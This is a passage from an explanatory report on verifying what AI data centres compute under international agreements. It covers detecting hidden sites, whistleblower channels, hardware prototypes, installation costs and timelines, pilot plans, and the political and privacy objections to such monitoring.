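Very large sites are hard to conceal. About 5,000 H100s draw 6 megawatts, so a site with 200,000 would draw about 240 megawatts, need cooling to match and take many people to build. Wasil and colleagues list satellite photographs, infrared images of waste heat and electricity records as ways to find one. Customs officers could also look for chip imports beyond what a country's declared sites need, and banks could report unusual purchases.

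Small sites are harder to detect from their power use. Scher and Thiergart judge 6 megawatts, about what 5,500 American homes consume, too little to be a useful clue. A 2023 estimate found that around 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Wasil and colleagues similarly expect coarse energy data to reveal only large violations. A government can also hide a site underground or next to something else that uses a lot of power, and it could make its own chips instead of importing them. Neither paper gives a size above which detection is certain.

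A prover could therefore divide a large project among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, which together would have the 100,000 chips a large run might require. They think a government might accept a 30 per cent increase in cost to stay hidden. The low-communication experiment described earlier suggests that slow links between the sites might not rule out dividing the work this way.

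Dividing the project creates other evidence, because twenty sites need twenty buildings, power connections and maintenance teams, as well as links between them. They also need as many chips as one large site, or somewhat more if training is less efficient. A chip registry would be equally likely to reveal that 100,000 chips were missing however the prover spread them out, which is a strong reason to count chips as well as search for buildings.

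### Smaller projects each year

Falling compute needs will make hidden sites harder to find. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold each year, and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If both trends continued for two years, a project that needs 5,000 H100s and 6 megawatts today would need the equivalent of about 560 H100s and

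6 ÷ (3² × 1.6²) ≈ 0.26 megawatts,

the consumption of roughly 240 American homes. These rates are estimates from 2024, and Scher and Thiergart note that automated AI research could speed up the algorithmic gains.

Better algorithms also help whoever has the most computing. Scher and Thiergart point out that a rule aimed only at the most capable systems could therefore concentrate on the largest owners of chips, since a small hidden site would probably remain behind them. But a rule meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of everyone's hands would require the registry to track smaller and smaller groups of chips as algorithms improve.

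### People who would know

More kinds of people could witness a hidden site than undeclared work at a known one. Besides the researchers and the officials who gave the orders, Baker and colleagues list construction workers, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and electricity, and people in finance, procurement and legal departments. Many of them would not need to understand AI to notice that a building full of computers was missing from the declaration.

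Staff who know about hidden computing also need a safe way to report it. A government could watch its staff and their computers, so Baker and colleagues propose that it regularly send employees to a building guarded by the verifier. Every visit would last the same time, whether or not the visitor had anything to report. Rewards could help too. Wasil and colleagues describe three people who revealed in 2016 that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

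How much whistleblowers add depends on how many people know about the hidden computing. Suppose each has a 0.5 per cent chance of talking in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one talks that year is 92 per cent with 500 people and 22 per cent with 50. These chances would be lower in a loyal group. National intelligence agencies, one of the six layers of verification, don't have to wait for someone to come forward. But they rarely explain how they know something, so a third country would find their evidence hard to check.

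### Boundary claims when hidden chips remain possible

A verifier that cannot rule out hidden sites can still estimate how many chips they might contain. Suppose the registry and the other evidence allow for 5,000 recent GPUs outside the example data centre, and everything inside it is accounted for.

A promise to serve that site's customers with model A is unaffected. A cap on research across the whole company becomes slightly less certain. If the company reports that research takes 10 per cent of its 200,000 accelerators, the real share could be about 12 per cent. A ban on secret deployment is weaker still, because 5,000 accelerators could generate 10 million tokens a second for hackers or propagandists, though they could hardly serve the general public without someone noticing.

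Whether a boundary record can show compliance with a ban on training depends on how large a run the ban allows. At Lucid Computing's speeds, 5,000 GPUs could complete 10²⁶ operations in about two months, so even a perfect boundary record could not support a claim that the company had trained nothing of that size. The same GPUs would need 16 years to complete 10²⁸ operations, so a claim that the company had trained nothing that large would be strong. That claim would become less useful over time. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, then in a little over four years 10²⁶ operations would achieve what 10²⁸ do now.

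## Installing the system: readiness, cost and consent

As of the end of 2026, nobody sells a complete system for verifying what a data centre does. Several teams have built parts of one, but few have tested those parts against an operator trying to defeat them. A government installing such a system would also need the operator, and perhaps a rival government, to accept it.

### What engineers have built

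Amodo's engineers have built a hardware bandwidth limiter, are studying whether fibre splitters work at current link speeds, and have begun to experiment with wiping memory. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), the firm is also working on replay for outside auditors.

Cankaya reports from a workshop on treaty verification that network cards with their own processors, like those in Amodo's prototype limiter, are easier to experiment with than FPGAs but less secure. The prototype is good evidence that a limiter can work in a real server, but rival states would probably want a version built on more secure hardware.

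Lucid Computing, a company of about 50 people, is developing software that runs in a trusted execution environment on the AI chip itself. The software checks whether the chip is running a particular model, or training one, and releases only a yes or no. The answer is only as trustworthy as the chip. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust a commercial chip maker to keep out foreign governments, let alone its own government. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judges that this type of hardware can already support claims about low-sensitivity computations at a limited scale. For the most sensitive work, it expects data centres to need serious investment in security.

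Other prototypes have each faced a narrow kind of cheating, or none:

| Prototype | Tested on | Cheating it faced |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's bandwidth monitor | Four A100 GPUs in two servers | Training that rarely exchanged updates, with no tampering |
| Kimpson's current probe | One H200 GPU | Short bursts of training hidden among declared inference |
| Cankaya's emulator | A model with 4 billion weights | None, since it reproduced honest runs |
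| Google's attested service | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | None by Google, which signed and checked its own statements |
| Anthropic's FlashProve | One H100 GPU and a model with 400 billion weights | Any false proof, but only in the mathematics |

On the last entry, Help Net Security notes that Anthropic's team doesn't promise that its paper, formally proved protocol and running code match. None of these tests included attacks on the monitoring equipment itself, which a state would also attempt.

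The gateway device existed only as a simulation in April 2026. *A system overview* leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to power them. If the prover supplies the electricity, it can switch off a recorder and blame a power cut, and the verifier would know that the hashes had stopped but not the reason.

### Who pays for the research

The field is small. Cankaya describes a workshop, initiated by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, that about 40 people attended. They mostly agreed that the first things to build are monitoring devices outside the chips and a sealed cluster for analysis. Cankaya thinks that a shortage of skilled people and money is holding the work back, and that one person with the right skills could make a noticeable difference. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* in May, which was backed by Longview Philanthropy, among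 others.

Much of the visible money comes from donors like these. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want the American government to do more. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues name verification as one of seven areas for action, to make agreements possible between parties that distrust each other. They are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want policies that cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research turns out to be less dangerous than people fear.

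Research on verification can meet that test if it has other uses. Anthropic expects proofs like FlashProve's to help customers confirm which model answered them and to help verify limits on the pace of development, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). But commercial demand may not cover everything a treaty needs. A bank might pay to know which model it is using, but has little reason to pay for a metal enclosure that blocks signals from a government's hidden radio transmitters.

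### How long installation would take

Published estimates range from no time at all to several years, largely because they refer to different things.

| Source | Time needed | What would then be ready |
|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers | None, given political will | Inspectors with access to staff, code and hardware |
| *A system overview* | Weeks or months | Taps and auditing clusters, added to existing data centres |
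| Scher and Thiergart | Less than two years | Bandwidth limits between groups of chips |
| Harack and colleagues | A few years | Special hardware in data centres, and a data centre that both sides have verified |

Cankaya's "weeks or months" is a design requirement, not a forecast. He wants governments to be able to install the system that quickly once they decide to, so he rules out new chips and unvalidated technology. The figure excludes the time engineers need to build prototypes and have others attack them. Harack and colleagues count from the start of a serious effort, include the time to build the hardware, and deliberately make pessimistic assumptions.

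The two also disagree about what the work involves. Cankaya's auditing room could be as small as three racks, and each side would need to trust only its own machines. If governments insisted on processors that both could trust, the work might take more than a few years.

Limited supply could also delay some of the equipment. Sampling the links between all the world's blocks of AI chips would use nearly six years of optical-switch production at the 2023 rate. Front-end taps don't need these switches, so the estimate of "weeks or months" is most believable for them.

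Waiting until after a treaty to do the research could be expensive if data centres had to stay shut until the tools were ready, as David (in Somerville) expects. At Cankaya's price of $2 per million tokens, the example data centre would lose about $2 billion in sales for each month it stayed shut.

The equipment itself would cost much less. Plan A, a 2026 proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together, estimates that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion worldwide, Rodriguez and Cox report. It also estimates that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The two figures are consistent. The world's AI chips would fill about 75 sites the size of the example data centre. Building all of those sites would cost roughly $700 billion, and 0.1 to 1 per cent of that is $0.7 billion to $7 billion.

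The estimate for the example data centre alone is $9 million to $93 million. Hard drives for a year of records (€45 million) and parts for the enclosures ($12 million to $52 million) could account for most or all of the $93 million, before counting the cost of guards. The estimate therefore looks low if the operator has to keep complete records for a year, and reasonable if it may delete them sooner.

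### Starting with one pod

It makes sense to install the system first where mistakes do the least harm. That means recording inference in one country, then letting outside auditors use the equipment, and offering it to a rival country only after both steps have worked. Engineers can settle a false alarm at home by talking to the operator, but the same alarm between rivals could start a diplomatic crisis. Inference should come before training because it fits inside one pod and is much easier to replay.

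A pilot could begin with one pod of 256 accelerators. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) describes a type of facility that might be suitable, designed to protect trained models from the most capable states. The paper says that builders could make one today with proven technology, and recommends it for pilots, national security and emergency services. The paper concedes that the facility's fixed software and limited connections would not suit most businesses. Those restrictions would help a pilot, because unchanging software is easier to replay exactly and a site with few connections has fewer cables to tap. The high security would also force engineers to deal early with the conflict between encrypting traffic and tapping it.

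The pilot should measure how often the equipment accuses an honest operator. If auditors replay 30,000 honest answers without a mismatch, they can be 95 per cent sure that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, because at that rate the chance of 30,000 clean results is

0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent.

With 3,200 checks a day, such a rate would produce about one false alarm every three days. The answers should come from busy and quiet hours and from several versions of the software, since load and software version both affect rounding.

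The auditors also need to know how often they miss a violation. To measure this, a separate team could secretly serve some answers from an unapproved model. If the auditors replayed 300 of these answers and caught every one, they could be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 1 in 100, though only for the methods the team had tried. The same team should try to smuggle a large file past the gateway, since the published figures for covert channels are still estimates.

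### Bringing in outside auditors

Once the equipment works for a cooperative operator, outside auditors could use it across a whole site. This would test tasks that a trial on one pod cannot, such as accounting for all the computing and investigating a mismatch when the operator's reputation is at stake.

Domestic auditors could also run a test that rivals could not. One team would see only the hashes, manifest and verdicts that a foreign verifier would see. Another would have full access to the company's staff, code and logs. At the example data centre, the company could divert 5,000 accelerators to undeclared work with the second team's knowledge, and the first team would try to detect it. If the first team repeatedly failed, a treaty that relied on detecting diversions of that size would be premature.

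American politicians seem more open to auditing AI than to licensing it. thezvi's *AI #176 Part 2* reports that Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, ruled out any formal licensing of AI under President Trump. But after the White House accord in September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called transparency and external auditing appropriate, according to thezvi's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*.

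China already has more of the legal framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models, and judges that they have not dramatically slowed innovation. Chinese regulators could therefore probably require a domestic pilot without a new kind of law. But registering a model with the Chinese government is very different from letting a foreign government check what a data centre runs.

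### Offering the equipment to a rival

The two governments could begin with pods that contain no secrets. Each country would run a pod with an openly published model and made-up requests, and the other would install its hash processor there. Both could then replay every answer on their own machines at home, before anyone built a shared auditing room.

Chinese developers have experience with a simpler version of this verification. The Chinese company Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and a tool called Kimi Vendor Verifier checks whether other companies serve them faithfully. Cankaya points out that this works only because anyone can download the models and compare their answers. A secret model needs the full system of hashes and sealed clusters.

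Each government could then invite the other to attack its pod by trying to extract a planted secret and to make a forbidden answer pass as an approved one. It would be encouraging if both attempts failed, but a state that had found a reliable attack would have good reason to hide it and use it against the real system. The governments should therefore publish the design early so that independent specialists, who gain from revealing flaws, can look for them too.

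It would be reasonable to connect pods that serve secret models only after these tests. A wider agreement would also need to include other countries that host AI chips or sell cloud computing, as Daley notes in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks). Otherwise, a company could move forbidden work abroad.

### Why governments and companies might refuse

Even if the equipment passed every test, a country would still have a rival's processor inside its most valuable data centres. *A system overview* describes three ways a malicious verifier could get secrets out: through the monitored fibre, through a hidden physical signal, or by recruiting the inspectors and guards. The gateway device and the enclosures deal with the first two. For the third, the prover could require inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

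A government might also refuse because it is ahead. Daley considers an agreement under which each side would declare its large training runs, so that neither could surprise the other. Such an agreement appeals to both sides if they expect any lead to be short. But a government that believes a large enough lead would give it a lasting advantage has little reason to warn its rival, even if the monitors leak nothing else.

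Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations and partly to develop the technology for an agreement. A longer lead might make China more willing to negotiate, but by Daley's reasoning it could make the United States less willing.

In 2025 the Chinese authorities rebuked Nvidia after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely, an episode Free Times cites to explain Chinese scepticism about Western verification technology. In 2026 a House committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, and the Senate's annual defence bill included a version of it, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses location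 tracking as a way to enforce export controls. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether a system presented as mutual verification would also help the United States cut off China's supply of chips.

That suspicion is a strong reason to use taps, which also work on Chinese chips, rather than rely on evidence signed by an American chip.

Some Chinese leaders have acknowledged the underlying danger. Cankaya quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in January 2025 that disorderly competition over AI would become a "gray rhino", a visible threat that people ignore. But the workshop's participants found that almost nobody in mainland China was working on verifying AI treaties. If only engineers from Western institutions design the system, China may see it as another Western control. Chinese engineers would need to join the hardware design early enough to change it.

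American companies have reasons both to support and to resist verification. As Rodriguez explains, a company that holds back alone risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, and verification could show that those rivals were holding back too. The disadvantages are more immediate, since engineers would have to freeze or log their software, and auditors might discover work that the company would rather not explain. Companies therefore have little reason to install the monitors first, though they have a reason to welcome a rule that binds everyone.

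### Customers' conversations

Customers have no part in these negotiations, although the recorder captures everything they write. The operator might have to store even a hospital's requests for a year, and hackers, courts or the operator's own government could obtain them.

Storing the records for less time would reduce the danger. Until May 2026, the US government's most demanding standard for its civilian agencies required them to keep complete recordings of their network traffic for 72 hours. At the example data centre, 72 hours of records would take up about 21 petabytes, which would fit on roughly €370,000 worth of hard drives. The verifier would have to make its challenges within three days and could not rescreen older traffic with better software. That loss is small if the rule concerns only which model ran, but it matters more if the rule forbids certain uses, because auditors may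 not recognise those until months later.

### Plan A and the fear of surveillance

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a year-by-year story of how the world could manage AI well up to 2040. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did so. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its authors give this plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

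Under the plan, chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centres that host them would have to register and accept inspections. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts about their work and be able to prove what code they ran. The chips would eventually carry software that let either the United States or China halt them at any time. Several critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon".

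Scott Alexander, a blogger who says in *Introducing Plan A* that he wrote some of the plan's text, replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares the plan with American rules for drugs such as Xanax, which also require makers and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Those rules cause paperwork and occasional severe shortages, but they have not produced a police state. He guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few per cent. People could keep their laptops and phones, because training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world. He accepts that the plan's ban on new openly published models after 2030 would be a real loss of freedom.

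The comparison is convincing for a register of chips, which concerns a small number of large companies. Baker and colleagues' threshold of thousands of chips also protects individuals, because inspectors would have no reason to look at home computers. The comparison is less convincing for a record of what people ask an AI system. American pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that doctors can search, but a year of conversations reveals far more about a person than a list of prescriptions.

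Drug rules also have no equivalent of the power to halt the chips. China objected in 2025 to the idea that Americans might disable its chips remotely, and Plan A would give both governments that power over each other. In a crisis, either could threaten services that the other's hospitals and banks had come to depend on. A recorder that uses passive splitters can't stop traffic, but the gateway device could, because all traffic passes through it. The two sides would therefore have to make sure that neither could shut it down alone.

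In *A system overview*, Cankaya wants auditors to be able to screen the recorder's data for new violations by changing only the software. Another concern about power is that a government could use this ability to search for its critics. Fist and colleagues would reject any new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies, and a searchable archive of conversations could fail that test.

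Cankaya's design already includes a safeguard, a simple, trusted machine that can refuse to run a screening program unless both the prover and the verifier have signed it. If these are rival states, each could then veto new searches. Within one country, the government might be able to force the company to sign, so a law would have to give the second signature to someone who could refuse, such as a court.
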